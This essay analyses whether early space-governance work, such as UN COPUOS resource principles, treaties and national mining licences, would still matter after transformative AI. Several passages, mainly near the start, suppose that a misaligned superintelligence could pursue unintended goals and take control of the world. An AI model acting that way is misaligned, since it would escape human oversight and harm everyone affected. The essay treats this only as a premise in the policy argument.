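Some sceptics think that early space rules have almost no chance of mattering, even if people finish them in time. Suppose AI becomes far more capable than humans (superintelligence). If it is misaligned, meaning it pursues goals its developers did not intend, and takes control, human agreements about asteroids would no longer matter. If it is aligned, it could design better rules than today's experts, and much faster. If one country, company or small group uses it to dominate everyone else, nobody could make that actor keep its promises.

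In the 2022 forum discussion of the 80,000 Hours profile, one commenter emphasised this case and thought a single AI system would probably end up in effective control of the world. The commenter suggested that if an aligned AI arrived in about 60 years, it could make all the space work done before then obsolete within another five years. Rules for interstellar settlement that AI makes obsolete will have helped nobody, whereas a health programme will at least have helped people in the meantime.

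Stone favours early work but accepts much of this. *3 stages of competition for the long term future* lists similar conditions under which space governance matters much less: human extinction, AI takeover, universal deference to a benevolent superintelligence, and control by a small group that doesn't care what others think. If those outcomes had a combined probability of 70%, a space rule would have at most a 30% chance of surviving and mattering, so the 50% survival figure in the invented example would be too high.

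This lowers both scores in the example by roughly the same proportion, so it does little to change their order. It is mainly a reason to work on AI before space. Domination by one company might be a partial exception, because a government that still controlled its own territory could enforce a licensing law against a company based there, while a treaty would depend on that same government choosing to act.

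Stone replies that many outcomes are possible between catastrophe and utopia. AI could be aligned with its owner but not with everyone else, or several powers could have advanced AI with competing goals. Robots might become good enough to build copies of themselves before any AI is wise enough to settle political disputes. Leaders might ignore good advice, or the law might keep AI out of government.

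A critic answered that it is hard to imagine an AI vastly better than humans at science but no better at law or diplomacy. This doesn't really address the case of rival owners, because two governments can both receive excellent advice and still want the same asteroid. The critic's more troubling point is that if AI made today's advantages in space permanent, it would presumably do the same for dictatorships, military power and class inequality, and nobody could fix all of those within ten years. In that case it would make more sense to work on the AI than on each thing it might make permanent.

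Fin Moorhouse, who wrote the 80,000 Hours profile, conceded most of the sceptical case in the 2022 discussion. He agreed that space was very unlikely to matter greatly this century without transformative AI, that solving alignment was basically a precondition for the long-term benefits, and that most early work on ideal governance probably would not survive. But he argued that anyone confident that none of it would survive should be equally doubtful about all attempts to improve governance or values before AI arrives, and he was not that doubtful. He thought a firm conclusion reached beforehand, such as that nobody should rush to settle space as soon as AI makes it possible, had some chance of making a difference. He was still much less excited about this work than about alignment and AI governance.

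This position is sensible, but it doesn't settle much, because a small chance of survival could mean one in five or one in five thousand. The case for spending a career on space governance depends on which it is.

The commenter's response is more useful for choosing between interventions. An aligned superintelligence would quickly overtake human work on finding out what would be best, but preparation might still be necessary to get people to care about anyone besides themselves. By that reasoning, a detailed human-written scheme for allocating asteroids has a poor chance of staying relevant, while a promise by governments not to take them all has a better chance because it would still be needed even if a superintelligence were advising them.

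### What might not wait

Moorhouse and MacAskill gave a fuller answer in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. They agree that leaving problems to later AI is often right. For example, searching for new drugs by hand can only make a difference until AI gets much better at it. But they think some problems arrive before AI can help, and some opportunities to solve later problems disappear early.

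MacAskill and Moorhouse's clearest example of an early problem is an attempt by humans to seize power. A group could take over a country or an AI company using moderately advanced AI, and a later superintelligence would not fix this if that group controlled it. Large-scale space industry, by contrast, will probably come after AI is very capable. MacAskill and Moorhouse list space governance among the problems where the opportunity to act closes early, not among those that arrive before superintelligence can help.

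They also suggest an agreement not to send settlement probes beyond the solar system for now, or without widespread approval. This would give people time to choose the rules with AI's help. A sceptic should probably mind this kind of rule least, although a single dominant actor could still break it.

Precedents are another reason to act early. The 2025 paper forecast that states would probably make major new agreements on the use of space by around 2027, and noted that the last significant one had lasted nearly 60 years almost unchanged. At the end of 2026, the closest thing to such an agreement on resources is the COPUOS working group's non-binding draft. The Outer Space Treaty's long life is also weaker evidence that precedents last than it seems. For most of those 60 years, nobody could have taken a large share of the Moon or an asteroid, so states gave up very little by keeping the non-appropriation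 rule.

Precedents can also form without any agreement. Stone points out that the Parker Solar Probe already collects sunlight in orbit around the Sun without legal trouble, and that the space agencies behind Hayabusa2 and OSIRIS-REx brought home asteroid samples and treated them as their own with little objection. The amounts are tiny, but taking material and collecting energy are the basic steps of building a Dyson swarm. If nobody distinguishes small-scale from large-scale use, a company could later claim to be doing what others have always done.

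MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that superintelligence would not necessarily make institutions or treaties much faster to negotiate, because people would still have to consult each other and governments would still have fixed terms and schedules. If technology advanced ten times faster, a nine-year negotiation would span 90 years of technological change at today's pace. Decision-makers may also need to learn the subject beforehand. They acknowledge that AI negotiators could find deals that human diplomats would miss, and that if governments trusted them, these delays could shrink considerably. But that trust might take years to develop.

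### Bargains before anyone knows the winner

The last argument is that a deal may be possible only while the outcome is uncertain. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes a possible agreement between the United States and China that whichever develops superintelligence first will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. Both might sign, because most people would prefer a guaranteed 20% of all power and resources to a 20% chance of having everything. Once one side has won, it no longer has this reason to share. Philosophers call uncertainty about one's own future position a veil of ignorance.

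A simple model illustrates how the opportunity shrinks. Suppose each side values a share *s* of the resources at √*s*, so a quarter of them is half as good as all of them. A side with a chance *p* of winning everything values the race at *p* and will accept any guaranteed share larger than *p*². If the leader has an 80% chance and its rival has a 20% chance, the leader needs 64% of the resources and the rival needs 4%, which leaves 32% to bargain over.

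In general, the amount left over is 1 − *p*² − (1 − *p*)², which simplifies to 2*p*(1 − *p*). It is 50% when the odds are even, 9.5% when one side has a 95% chance of winning, and zero once the winner is certain. On this model, an advocate would lose most of the opportunity well before the race ended.

In the model, the bargain can also fail in two ways while the outcome is still open. If both sides are overconfident, each believing it has an 80% chance of winning, together they demand 128% of the resources and no division can satisfy them both. If a leader values resources in direct proportion to their amount, perhaps because it wants to fill as many galaxies as possible with whatever it cares about, a guaranteed 20% is no better than a 20% chance of everything. Two such leaders with accurate beliefs would gain nothing from a deal unless it also spared them the losses of a war.

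Even a deal that both sides want has to hold after one of them wins. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that making such promises credible is very challenging, and hope that AI could help, for example by letting each country verify that the other's automated military is bound by the treaty. But AI good enough to enforce the deal might arrive only when both sides can already see who is ahead. Uncertainty about the winner raises the chance of finishing an agreement, but by itself does little to raise the chance that the agreement survives.

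80,000 Hours gives a different reason why early agreement might be easier: governments care so little about the very distant future that they might give up claims there to appear cooperative. It adds that this may not hold in practice. Short timelines would weaken the argument further, because a government that expected to reach other stars within a few decades would have much less reason to give up claims to them.

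### Why longer timelines may favour starting now

Stone argues that space governance is more urgent if rapid AI-driven progress comes closer to 2060 than 2030, because companies may have built large mining operations on asteroids or the Moon by then. Whoever owned that equipment could use advanced AI to expand it before anyone else could start. Rules made now for ordinary space companies would then help determine who had that lead.

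Forethought reaches a compatible conclusion about a broader class of work. It estimates that efforts to improve the future, apart from preventing AI takeover, probably have the most impact if AI research is not fully automated for at least ten years. This is mainly because humans are more likely to stay in control on those timelines, so the improvements are more likely to matter. Forethought is unsure whether the work becomes easier or harder on longer timelines.

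The risk of washout weighs against Stone's argument, since 80,000 Hours thinks early efforts are more likely to wash out the further off large-scale settlement is. Suppose a law that takes effect in 2028 has a 3% chance each year of being repealed or becoming irrelevant. It has a 78% chance of lasting until 2036, but only a 38% chance of lasting until 2060. Stone's argument can still hold if the law's effects outlast the law. A rule that prevented one company from controlling most asteroid mining in the 2040s would have achieved much of its purpose even if a government repealed it in 2050, but a rule about how to divide sunlight in 2060 would have to stay in force until then.

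A commenter on *broad timelines*, a forum post, is very uncertain but doubts that this kind of work has more impact on longer timelines. The commenter also expects projects designed for short timelines to remain useful if AI takes longer, and thinks the reverse is less often true. The invented example has the same asymmetry. Choosing the clause when the hazard is really 2% loses 0.023 of relevance, while choosing the agreement when the hazard is really 10% loses 0.044.

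## Consensus agreements at the United Nations

The UN agreement in the invented example took nine years. Real space agreements have taken from six months to more than nine years, and the time seems to depend mainly on whether the strongest states had settled the big questions before formal talks began.

### How a proposal moves through COPUOS

COPUOS meets as a full committee and has two subcommittees, one for legal questions and one for scientific and technical ones. Each holds one session a year, so a proposal that fails at one session usually waits about twelve months for the next.

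The current work on space resources has gone through most of the stages. The Legal Subcommittee put the topic on its agenda for general discussion in 2017, and COPUOS agreed to set up a working group in 2021. *Working Group on Legal Aspects of Space Resource Activities*, a page by the UN Office for Outer Space Affairs (UNOOSA), gives the timetable. Members would agree on a detailed work plan in 2022, collect information and hold a conference in 2023 and 2024, exchange views on principles in 2025, prepare a draft in 2026 and finish it in 2027. A finished draft goes to the full committee for "consensus agreement", and then possibly to the General Assembly, which could adopt it as a resolution.

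Consensus means that no member objects, so any one of the 110 members can stop a proposal when COPUOS decides whether to put it on the agenda, what mandate and work plan to give a working group, or whether to accept the group's text. A state can also delay a proposal without opposing it, by holding up the paperwork that all the proposals depend on.

*COPUOS at a turning point* (Martinez, 2026) reports that the full committee ended its June 2026 session without adopting a report, leaving COPUOS and both subcommittees with no agreed agenda or schedule for 2027. One dispute was over the term "developing countries". The United States had rejected it in February in favour of "countries in special situations", but China and several other delegations insisted on the older term. The committee left Italy, its chair, to seek a deal on the 2027 agenda at the General Assembly in October.

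A single state can block a text in COPUOS but not in the General Assembly, where a majority can adopt it. In 1982, after COPUOS had failed to agree on principles for satellite television, the Assembly adopted them by 107 votes to 13. But such resolutions are not binding, and the United States voted against this one. If the text is a treaty, each government must also decide whether to join. A government that stays out can't stop others from joining, but if it has most of the rockets, its absence may be as damaging as blocking the treaty.

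Martinez argues that the committee's growth has made consensus slower and the results weaker. Suppose each member independently had a 99% chance of accepting a text. With the 28 members COPUOS had when it negotiated the Outer Space Treaty, the chance that all would accept is 0.99²⁸, or about 75%. With 110 members, it is 33%. States often follow a bloc, so the true effect must be smaller. The vocabulary dispute was also largely between the United States and China, and a smaller group would have to include both to matter.

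A SpaceNews article argues that COPUOS needs to rethink how it uses consensus. The committee's members seem unlikely to agree, since Martinez reports that they firmly support keeping the consensus rule.

Much of a UN negotiation is spent waiting between meetings. The United Nations' *Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, Legal Subcommittee, 65th session*, a transcript from April 2026, records that the resources group held four formal and four informal meetings during that session and planned up to six more before the next session. UNOOSA lists two earlier online meetings, each scheduled for 90 minutes. If all six planned meetings take place and are equally long, the group will negotiate for nine hours between the two sessions. Governments could easily find more time, but extra meetings help only if governments are willing to compromise.

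### How long past agreements took

The table counts from the start of formal work on each text to its adoption, using the dates in UN records.

| Agreement | Formal work began | Text adopted | Time taken | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outer Space Treaty | June 1966 | December 1966 | 6 months | Binding, in force from October 1967, 118 parties |
| Moon Agreement | Spring 1972 | December 1979 | About 7½ years | Binding, in force from July 1984, fewer than 20 parties |
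| Long-term sustainability guidelines | February 2010 | June 2019 | 9 years 4 months | 21 voluntary guidelines on operating safely and limiting debris |
| Principles on space resources | 2021 | 2027 (planned) | 6 years (planned) | Non-binding, still a draft |

The Outer Space Treaty was negotiated quickly partly because much of its content already existed. In December 1963 the General Assembly had adopted a declaration of legal principles that ruled out national appropriation, and in June 1966 the United States and the Soviet Union each submitted a draft treaty. Even counting from the declaration, the treaty took three years, less than half as long as the Moon Agreement.

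The resources principles will have taken ten years if they are finished on time, counting from 2017, when the Legal Subcommittee first took up the subject. The principles on remote sensing, which cover photographing other countries from satellites, also took about a decade before the General Assembly adopted them unanimously in 1986. Remote sensing divided states that had the technology from states that didn't, much as mining does today. The remote sensing principles became influential even though they were not binding, so they are probably the most encouraging precedent for the resources group.

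The Moon Agreement is the most discouraging of these agreements. According to the space lawyer Salmeri, interest in mining the Moon had grown after the Apollo missions brought back rock samples. The agreement declares the Moon and its natural resources "the common heritage of mankind" and bars anyone from owning resources still in place. It also commits its parties to set up an international regime once mining is about to become feasible, an early example of a trigger clause. The regime should share the benefits equitably, with special consideration for developing countries.

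COPUOS, whose members included the United States and the Soviet Union, approved the Moon Agreement by consensus, but neither country then joined it. In the United States, space-settlement enthusiasts in the L5 Society campaigned against ratification, and the government never ratified it. China has not joined either. The Orange County Bar Association's *Lunar Space Resource Utilization* (2025) says the few states that did join have never developed ways to carry out its provisions.

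Consensus at COPUOS, which meets in Vienna, is therefore weak evidence that an agreement will change what states do. Hasan Abbas, a member of Pakistan's delegation, argues in an interview with the Open Lunar Foundation that consensus makes outcomes durable. The Moon Agreement has lasted, but delegates could easily accept it because their governments remained free to ignore it. On the three-factor test, it was completed and has survived, but it has had almost no effect on the states most able to mine the Moon.

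### The draft principles on space resources

COPUOS published the resources group's *Initial draft set of recommended principles for space resource activities* in March 2025, although the work plan had scheduled a draft for 2026. Several revisions followed. According to Ünüvar, in the consolidated draft of September 2026 the chair, Steven Freeland, selected, combined or removed competing versions of many provisions.

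Freeland and Ahmed's *Updated draft set of recommended principles for space resource activities* (2025) contains the text as it stood in July 2025. Part 1 covers concepts on which the group had a broad common understanding, although much of the wording was still in dispute. It does not settle who owns extracted material. Under the draft, all states are free to conduct space resource activities as long as these do not amount to national appropriation, which nothing in the principles authorises. That wording could be read as consistent with the American and Luxembourg mining laws, or with the view that those laws are illegal.

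The provisions on sharing benefits are similarly general. They require space resource activities to be for the benefit of all humankind, but the draft has no formula, fund or authority for distributing anything. One member proposed that states explore UN arrangements for "the equitable sharing of benefits". Another proposal was for states to consider a special international body to check compliance. The group had not yet discussed either proposal in detail. A disputed sentence in the preamble would make explicit that the principles create no legally binding rights or obligations.

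Some less prominent provisions could matter more to who gets space resources. States must give due regard to countries that cannot take part yet but may want to later. They must preserve free access to all areas of celestial bodies and restore the places they mine to their original condition "to the greatest extent practicable". A company that had taken an asteroid apart could hardly restore it and would presumably argue that restoration was not practicable, but a government that objected could cite the text.

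None of the July 2025 principles mentions AI or limits how much anyone may extract. The Outer Space Treaty sets no such limit either, and the Moon Agreement anticipates mining without distinguishing a small mine from the dismantling of a whole asteroid. The working group's mandate does direct members to consider the "innovative and evolving nature" of the technology. The draft also allows states to revise the principles through COPUOS as mining develops, but a revision would again need consensus, and by then the state with the most mining equipment would have the strongest reason to refuse.

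In July 2025, the draft's definition of space resources still contained bracketed wording that would exclude solar energy, along with satellite orbits and radio spectrum. If that wording is adopted, the principles will cover mining Mercury to build solar collectors but not collecting the energy itself. The exclusion is understandable in a document about mining, but it would leave the largest resource in the solar system to the general rules of the Outer Space Treaty.

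The group still officially aims to reach consensus by 2027. It has some reasons for optimism because it started drafting early, the text is voluntary, and the Legal Subcommittee endorsed its progress report without objection in April 2026. The next session, planned for April 2027, would be the natural time to approve a final text before the full committee meets that summer.

The United States' position gives less reason for optimism. In 2021 it saw "neither a need nor a practical basis" for a comprehensive regime on space resources, according to Opinio Juris' *Space Resource Discussions in the UN Committee* (2021), but it supported setting up the working group if the plan was pragmatic. UNOOSA lists written contributions from 18 states on what the draft should contain, including China and Russia but not the United States. The Orange County Bar Association doubts that the major space powers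 can agree on the draft, because the draft's reference to "equitable access" resembles the language of the Moon Agreement.

The principles could be finished in 2027, most likely with the benefit-sharing language weakened further. A delay of a year or two would not be surprising, since the committee failed to agree on an agenda, but it would not greatly change the principles' relevance. If the deadline has a 50% chance of arriving within ten years, with the same risk each year, each extra year lowers the chance of finishing in time by about 7%.

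The larger problem is how long a binding treaty would take afterwards. If states began negotiating one in 2028 and it took about 12 years to go from first negotiations to entry into force, as the Moon Agreement did, it would take effect in 2040. On the same assumption about the deadline, there would be only about a 40% chance that the deadline had not already passed. This estimate does not account for whether the United States and China would join.

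UNISPACE IV is meant to add political weight to this work. It would follow large UN space conferences in 1968, 1982 and 1999. UNOOSA's *UNISPACE IV Non Paper* argues for 2027 because talks on space resources, lunar activities and long-term sustainability all reach a critical stage that year, which is also the 60th anniversary of the Outer Space Treaty. COPUOS's *UNISPACE IV negotiating document* describes the conference as a special session of the committee, open to every UN member and lasting up to ten days. It gives 12 to 23 July 2027 as possible dates and lists space resources among the topics.

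In June 2026 many states supported holding the conference in 2027, but there was no consensus. Austria offered to pay a significant part of the cost as host, but other governments would have to cover the rest. Italy was to hold further informal consultations. Even if the conference goes ahead, ten days on traffic, debris, the Moon and resources will leave little time for negotiating who gets what. It would probably be most useful for getting ministers to endorse principles that delegates had already finished.

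### How states agreed on the UN Charter in two months

Governments can move much faster when they have to. Fifty nations signed the UN Charter on 26 June 1945, 62 days after their conference opened in San Francisco, and it came into force that October. *Research note on the UN Charter*, by van der Merwe and Hadshar (Forethought, January 2026), examines how they did it. The note is rough and based on 20 hours of research, so its historical judgements are tentative, but the chronology is well documented.

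The two months in San Francisco followed several years of preparation. Leo Pasvolsky, an official at the US State Department, began work on a postwar organisation in 1939. The effort stalled, then resumed in 1942, when a special subcommittee met 45 times in nine months. By the end of 1943, the American draft already had an assembly of all members, a secretariat, a court and a small council in which the great powers held a veto. The United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and China agreed on the outline in about seven weeks in 1944 at Dumbarton Oaks, in Washington. Most other countries joined the process only after the main decisions had been made.

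The Charter took more than three years, measured from 1942. It helped that a few states did nearly all the drafting, with full-time staff and the attention of their leaders. They were wartime allies and had all watched the League of Nations fail. The United States and China have no common enemy today, although a frightening advance in AI might conceivably give them a similar reason to cooperate.

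American politicians also prepared for ratification. The Senate had kept the United States out of the League, so Roosevelt brought Republicans into the planning early, and in 1943 both houses of Congress passed resolutions supporting an international organisation. The State Department then ran its first major publicity campaign, sending the text of the Dumbarton Oaks proposals to more than 1.25 million people. The Moon Agreement had no comparable effort behind it. Anyone trying to repeat the Charter's success would need to start building domestic support well before the diplomats finished negotiating.

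The great powers supported the UN in return for a permanent veto in the Security Council. Van der Merwe and Hadshar think some form of veto was close to inevitable because both Congress and Stalin demanded one, so a longer negotiation might not have avoided it. The scope of the veto was less settled. From 1946 the Soviet Union used it widely, including against applications for membership, which helped make the UN largely ineffective during the Cold War.

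The rules then proved very hard to change. States have amended the Charter only five times, all between 1965 and 1973 and all to make room for a larger membership. A review conference scheduled for 1955 never took place. An emergency agreement on space might likewise give the leading AI powers a permanent veto over any later division of resources, and everyone else might accept it because they had no time to bargain for better terms.

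An agreement made in haste can also omit the most important development. The delegates in San Francisco signed the Charter 20 days before the first nuclear test, which most of them did not know was coming. The United States proposed international control of atomic energy through the Baruch Plan in June 1946, but Soviet opposition had defeated it by the end of the year. States that rush to conclude an AI agreement might similarly leave out space, and find it far harder to settle once one of them has a lead.

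### What an unfinished negotiation leaves behind

If the deadline comes before COPUOS has finished, its drafts will still exist, and the history of the UN Charter shows that a prepared text can be very influential if the right people use it. At Dumbarton Oaks, the American proposal became the basis for discussion largely because it was the most complete. The State Department had drawn on a report by the Commission to Study the Organization of Peace, a private group led by the historian James Shotwell, so a few people outside government helped shape the Charter.

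An emergency meeting on space could use parts of the resources draft in the same way. Its provisions on notifying others, avoiding interference and consulting before conflicts would save time, especially if governments called an emergency convention on AI. The version of that convention summarised in Forethought's *Article Series* would coincide with only a one-month pause in frontier AI development. But the draft offers little on dividing resources, where a leader and its rivals would most need help.

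The negotiation also produces a record of what each state wants. According to the Orange County Bar Association, China supports further talks but insists that any framework stay within existing space law. Negotiators who know this can avoid wasting days on proposals that Beijing would reject. But states formed these positions when nobody could mine much in space, and they may abandon them if they learn that a rival could soon control most of the Sun's output. States can also change their minds for reasons unrelated to space, as the sudden American objection to "developing countries" suggests.

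Delegates who have worked together for years may find it easier to tell a bluff from a real objection. How much this would help depends on who conducts the emergency talks. Leaders and their closest advisers would probably negotiate any bargain over superintelligence themselves, and few of them will have attended the UN meetings in Vienna on lunar resources.

If emergency talks failed, existing law would still apply. The Outer Space Treaty would forbid national appropriation but protect free use of space and each owner's right to its equipment. This would be attractive to a country with a large lead, because it could build collectors and mines without formally claiming territory. The consensus requirement makes this worse, because a state that benefits from the existing rules can block new ones.

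Sceptics can go further and argue that great powers would ignore the drafts, the relationships and the default. Gladwyn Jebb, who led Britain's planning for the UN, thought that the League had failed because the great powers disagreed on essentials, and that until they agreed "no international machine however perfect will ever work". In San Francisco, civil society groups persuaded governments to include human rights and education in the Charter, but governments ignored them on security, the veto and the trusteeship of colonies. Control of the solar system seems much more like these last issues than like human rights or education.

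This argument is largely convincing for attempts to impose a division on a state that doesn't want one. It is weaker where the great powers want a deal and need wording that others will accept. The United States and the Soviet Union took the Outer Space Treaty through the UN even though they could have signed a treaty between themselves, and in 1945 the great powers wanted fifty signatures on the Charter, not just their own four. An advocate with a good proposal for sharing benefits should therefore try to get it into a major government's drafts rather than rely on a working group where that government can veto it.

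In the invented example, an unfinished agreement had to be worth 36% of a finished one to match the national clause. The resources principles might well reach that level, but only because finishing them would add so little. They would be voluntary even if adopted, and a government that needed wording in an emergency could copy a late draft almost as easily as an adopted resolution. A treaty on dividing space resources would be worth far more once in force, so delay would forfeit far more of its value.

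## National laws and licences

A binding UN treaty on space resources might not take effect until 2040. In 2015, six months after the first vote in the House of Representatives, the United States enacted a law letting companies own what they mine in space. Governments can also fine or imprison people who break national law, which no UN body can do. But a national law applies only to companies the government can control, and the next government can repeal it.

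### How a rule reaches a company

In the United States, Congress passes a statute that forbids an activity without a licence. An agency decides who gets one and on what conditions, checks that licence holders comply, and penalises those who don't. Three agencies do this for space, and a single mission may need approval from more than one.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) licenses launches and re-entries. American companies need its permission even to launch from another country. It also reviews what a rocket will carry, and can refuse a payload that would threaten US national security, foreign policy or international obligations. With this power, the government probably wouldn't need a new law to stop a company from sending self-copying mining machines to an asteroid.

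The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) licenses satellites' radio transmissions, and uses those licences to regulate other things, such as how soon an operator must dispose of a dead satellite. In April 2026, for example, it authorised AST SpaceMobile to operate 248 satellites subject to conditions, according to Greenberg Traurig's *The GT Space Report* (2026). But the FCC's authority comes from its control of radio, so a spacecraft that communicated only by laser might fall outside that authority.

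The Commerce Department licenses private satellites that take pictures of Earth. It is also testing a service to help operators avoid collisions.

In 2018, Swarm Technologies, a Californian start-up, launched four satellites on an Indian rocket after the FCC had refused to license them because they were so small that radar might lose track of them. The company later paid $900,000 and agreed to years of extra reporting, so American law did reach a launch from Indian soil, but only after the satellites were in orbit. Enforcement after launch was adequate for four tiny satellites, but it would not be for a factory that could copy itself.

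Mining is the largest gap in this system. The 2015 law required the president to report within 180 days on which agencies should supervise mining. More than ten years later, the Commerce Department was still proposing a process for "novel space activities" that existing rules don't clearly cover. According to Greenberg Traurig, applying would be voluntary, the Commerce Secretary would start from a presumption of approval, and decisions would generally take no more than 120 days. A mining company would still need launch and radio licences, but no agency would clearly be responsible for supervising its work on an asteroid.

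Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty requires continuing supervision, so the government will eventually have to assign that job to an agency. Advocates could ask for a condition on large-scale extraction while officials are still designing the process. The presumption of approval makes a strict limit unlikely, but requiring companies to report how much they have extracted seems achievable.

### Four laws on space resources

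The United States, Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan all let companies own what they extract. The conditions are very different.

| Country | What a company gets | Main conditions | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | The right to own, use and sell the resources it obtains | Compliance with US law and international obligations | 6 months from the first House vote (21 May 2015) to enactment (25 November 2015) |
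| Luxembourg | Resources are "capable of being owned" | Government authorisation for each mission, head office in Luxembourg, suitable shareholders and managers, risk assessment, audited accounts | 8½ months from filing the bill (15 November 2016) to entry into force (1 August 2017) |
| United Arab Emirates | Property rights over resources from authorised activities | Permit, safeguards against damage and contamination, annual reports | About 3½ years from the 2019 law taking effect to the first permit rules taking effect (29 June 2023) |
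| Japan | Ownership on taking possession of resources mined under an approved plan | Licence, with a plan giving the purpose, place, duration and methods | 6 months from promulgation (23 June 2021) to entry into force (23 December 2021) |

The American dates come from the U.S. Congress' *U.S. Commercial Space Launch Competitiveness Act* (2015), and the text comes from the U.S. Code's *Space Resource Commercial Exploration and Utilization* (2023). The Japanese source is Japanese Law Translation's *Act on the Promotion of Business Activities for Exploring and Developing Space* (2021). An earlier translation on the same government site, *Act on the Promotion of Business Activities for the Exploration and Development* (2021), gives the December date as the act's own date.

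Luxembourg's act contains no starting date. The government announced 1 August in the Luxembourg Space Agency's *Luxembourg is the first European nation to offer a legal framework* (2017), but the law firm Arendt & Medernach gives 2 August in *Luxembourg law on the exploration and use of space resources* (2017).

The Emirati delay matters much more than these discrepancies. *Federal Law No. (12) of 2019* (2019) left the conditions for mining permits to later Cabinet rules. Nasir, in *UAE's national space law comes into effect*, dates the law's start to December 2019, and Gulf News implies early 2020. The first general permit rules, *Cabinet Resolution Concerning the Regulations of Permits for Space Activities* (2023), took effect only in June 2023. In July 2026, the country's space agency was still giving companies 90 days to obtain the licences they needed, according to Aletihad's *UAE Space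 Agency announces 90-day grace period for space sector entities* (2026). An intervention is finished only when its rules start to apply, so the two years that the invented example allows for a national clause could easily be too short.

All four laws also gave mining companies something they wanted. None limits how much a company may take or requires it to share the proceeds with other countries. A law that did either would face much more opposition, so it would probably take longer to pass than the six months Congress needed in 2015.

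The Luxembourg Chamber of Deputies' *Projet de loi sur l'exploration et l'utilisation des ressources de l'espace* (2016) contains both the original bill and the less strict law it became. The bill would have put a time limit on each authorisation, provided for a possible payment to the treasury, and let ministers add conditions to missions they had already approved. The law dropped all three provisions, leaving a fee of up to €500,000 to cover administrative costs. The power to add conditions would have been the most useful for resource allocation, because a mission that looked modest at approval might later grow enormously.

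Ministers can still set limits when they authorise a mission, because the Luxembourg Space Agency's *Law of July 20th 2017* (2017) allows an authorisation to include "the limits that could be associated with the mission". Mining without an authorisation can lead to five years in prison and a fine of €1.25 million. A court can also order the operation to stop, with a penalty of up to €1 million for each day it continues. Over a year that comes to at most €365 million, less than 0.4% of revenue for a company earning €100 billion. For managers who live on Earth, prison would probably be a stronger deterrent.

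Two of the laws could help companies secure particular sites. Under *Cabinet Resolution No. (204) of 2025 Regarding the Space Resources Regulations* (2025), the Emirati agency keeps a database of where its licensees operate and may use it to determine "priority rights at the national level". Japan normally publishes where each licensee plans to mine and for how long. These lists don't bind other countries, but if several governments agreed to respect each other's lists, they would have something close to a land registry for the Moon without anyone claiming sovereignty. The best sites would then go to whoever applied first.

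None of the laws mentions sunlight. Luxembourg's explanatory notes define space resources as things that can be extracted, which seems to exclude sunlight. The other definitions are broad enough that whether they cover it is arguable, although it is hard to see how a company would take possession of sunlight, as Japan's act requires.

### Orbits and radio spectrum

Governments already allocate one space resource, the frequencies and orbits that satellites use, on a first-come, first-served basis. A satellite operator applies to its national regulator, which files the operator's plans with the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications. In most frequency bands, later applicants have to coordinate with earlier ones to avoid interfering with them. Companies planning orbital data centres will need to follow the same process for their radio links.

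The ITU generally gives countries seven years to start operating their satellites, to discourage them from reserving places in orbit they don't intend to use. In some heavily used bands, large constellations must also have 10% of their satellites in place within two years of the end of that period, half within five years and all within seven. A filing made in 2026 could therefore protect places for satellites that don't fly until 2040, a very long time if AI transforms industry in the 2030s.

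Nobody owns an orbit under this system, so it doesn't conflict with the non-appropriation rule, but an operator that keeps replacing its satellites can often stay in the same orbit for decades. Companies can also transfer spectrum rights if their regulator agrees. In May 2026, for example, the FCC approved the transfer of about 65 megahertz from EchoStar to SpaceX.

The ITU cannot fine an operator that ignores its rules. It relies on governments to put those rules into their licences, which gives a large national regulator considerable influence over who can use space. The FCC could, for example, approve fewer satellites than an operator requested, or require the operator to leave room for later constellations.

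There is also a precedent for reserving a share for countries that aren't ready to use it. In 1988, ITU members reserved a position in geostationary orbit, with some frequencies, for every country, including those with no satellites. Many have never put a satellite in theirs. The reservations have survived partly because several operators can share a position by using different frequencies, so an unused reservation deprives others of relatively little. A mining company would lose far more by leaving a fifth of the Moon's ice untouched for latecomers. Still, the ITU reservations show that a share can be set aside for poorer countries in practice, which the Moon Agreement never achieved. ITU members meet every three or four years to revise the radio rules, next in 2027.

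### Executive orders and the EU Space Act

A president can change American space policy in a day by executive order. In April 2020, Trump signed one declaring that the United States does not view outer space "as a global commons". It also directed the State Department to oppose any attempt to treat the Moon Agreement as customary law, and to negotiate arrangements with other countries on the use of space resources. The Artemis Accords followed six months later.

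More recent presidential actions have mostly aimed to increase space activity. An August 2025 order told officials to speed up or remove environmental reviews of launches and asked the Commerce Department for a way to authorise novel missions. On 20 August 2026, Trump signed a policy that aims for more than 1,000 launches and re-entries a year by 2030, according to CSIS's *Space Launch Capacity and Contenders* (2026). Advocates of mining restrictions would be working against this push for more activity. Transparency rules or site registries might have a better chance, because companies also benefit from knowing where their competitors plan to operate.

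The European Union is pursuing more restrictive rules, and the process has been much slower. The European Commission sent its proposed Space Act to the Council and Parliament on 26 June 2025. The Council of the EU's *Regulation on the safety, resilience and sustainability of space activities* (2026) is a progress report from May 2026. The Office of Space Commerce's *EU Space Act Update (May 2026)* (2026) records that every member state still had a formal reservation on the text at that point. The treatment of foreign operators was among the open issues.

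Andrius Kubilius, the EU's space commissioner, hoped for an agreement on the Space Act in the second half of 2026, according to Agence Europe's *Member States note progress on Space Act*. The Journal of Space Commerce expected the final negotiations between the Council and Parliament to begin only late that year. The Commission originally wanted the rules to apply from 2030, four and a half years after it proposed them. They would cover safety, debris and security, but not ownership.

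The EU Space Act shows how a government with few rockets can influence foreign companies. If operators must meet EU standards to serve European customers, an American company has a reason to comply even though Europe doesn't license its launches. This works well for satellite internet, but a company building solar collectors in orbit around the Sun for its own use might have no European customers to lose.

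### If nearly every rocket is American

Jackson Wagner, an aerospace engineer, argued in the 2022 discussion of the 80,000 Hours profile that it focused too much on the UN and too little on American policy. He thought American laws could plausibly matter as much as UN agreements, even in the long run, because they would be more detailed and forceful than anything the whole world could agree on, and easier for American advocates to influence.

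Wagner accepted that universal treaties make sense for dangers that any country could cause, such as a reckless launch of self-copying probes. But he saw many other questions as a matter of influencing whoever leads the expansion into space, which he expected to be the United States and SpaceX. He also suggested approaching SpaceX directly. He thought the company was unlikely to give up its plans for Mars but might listen to ideas about governing a settlement there.

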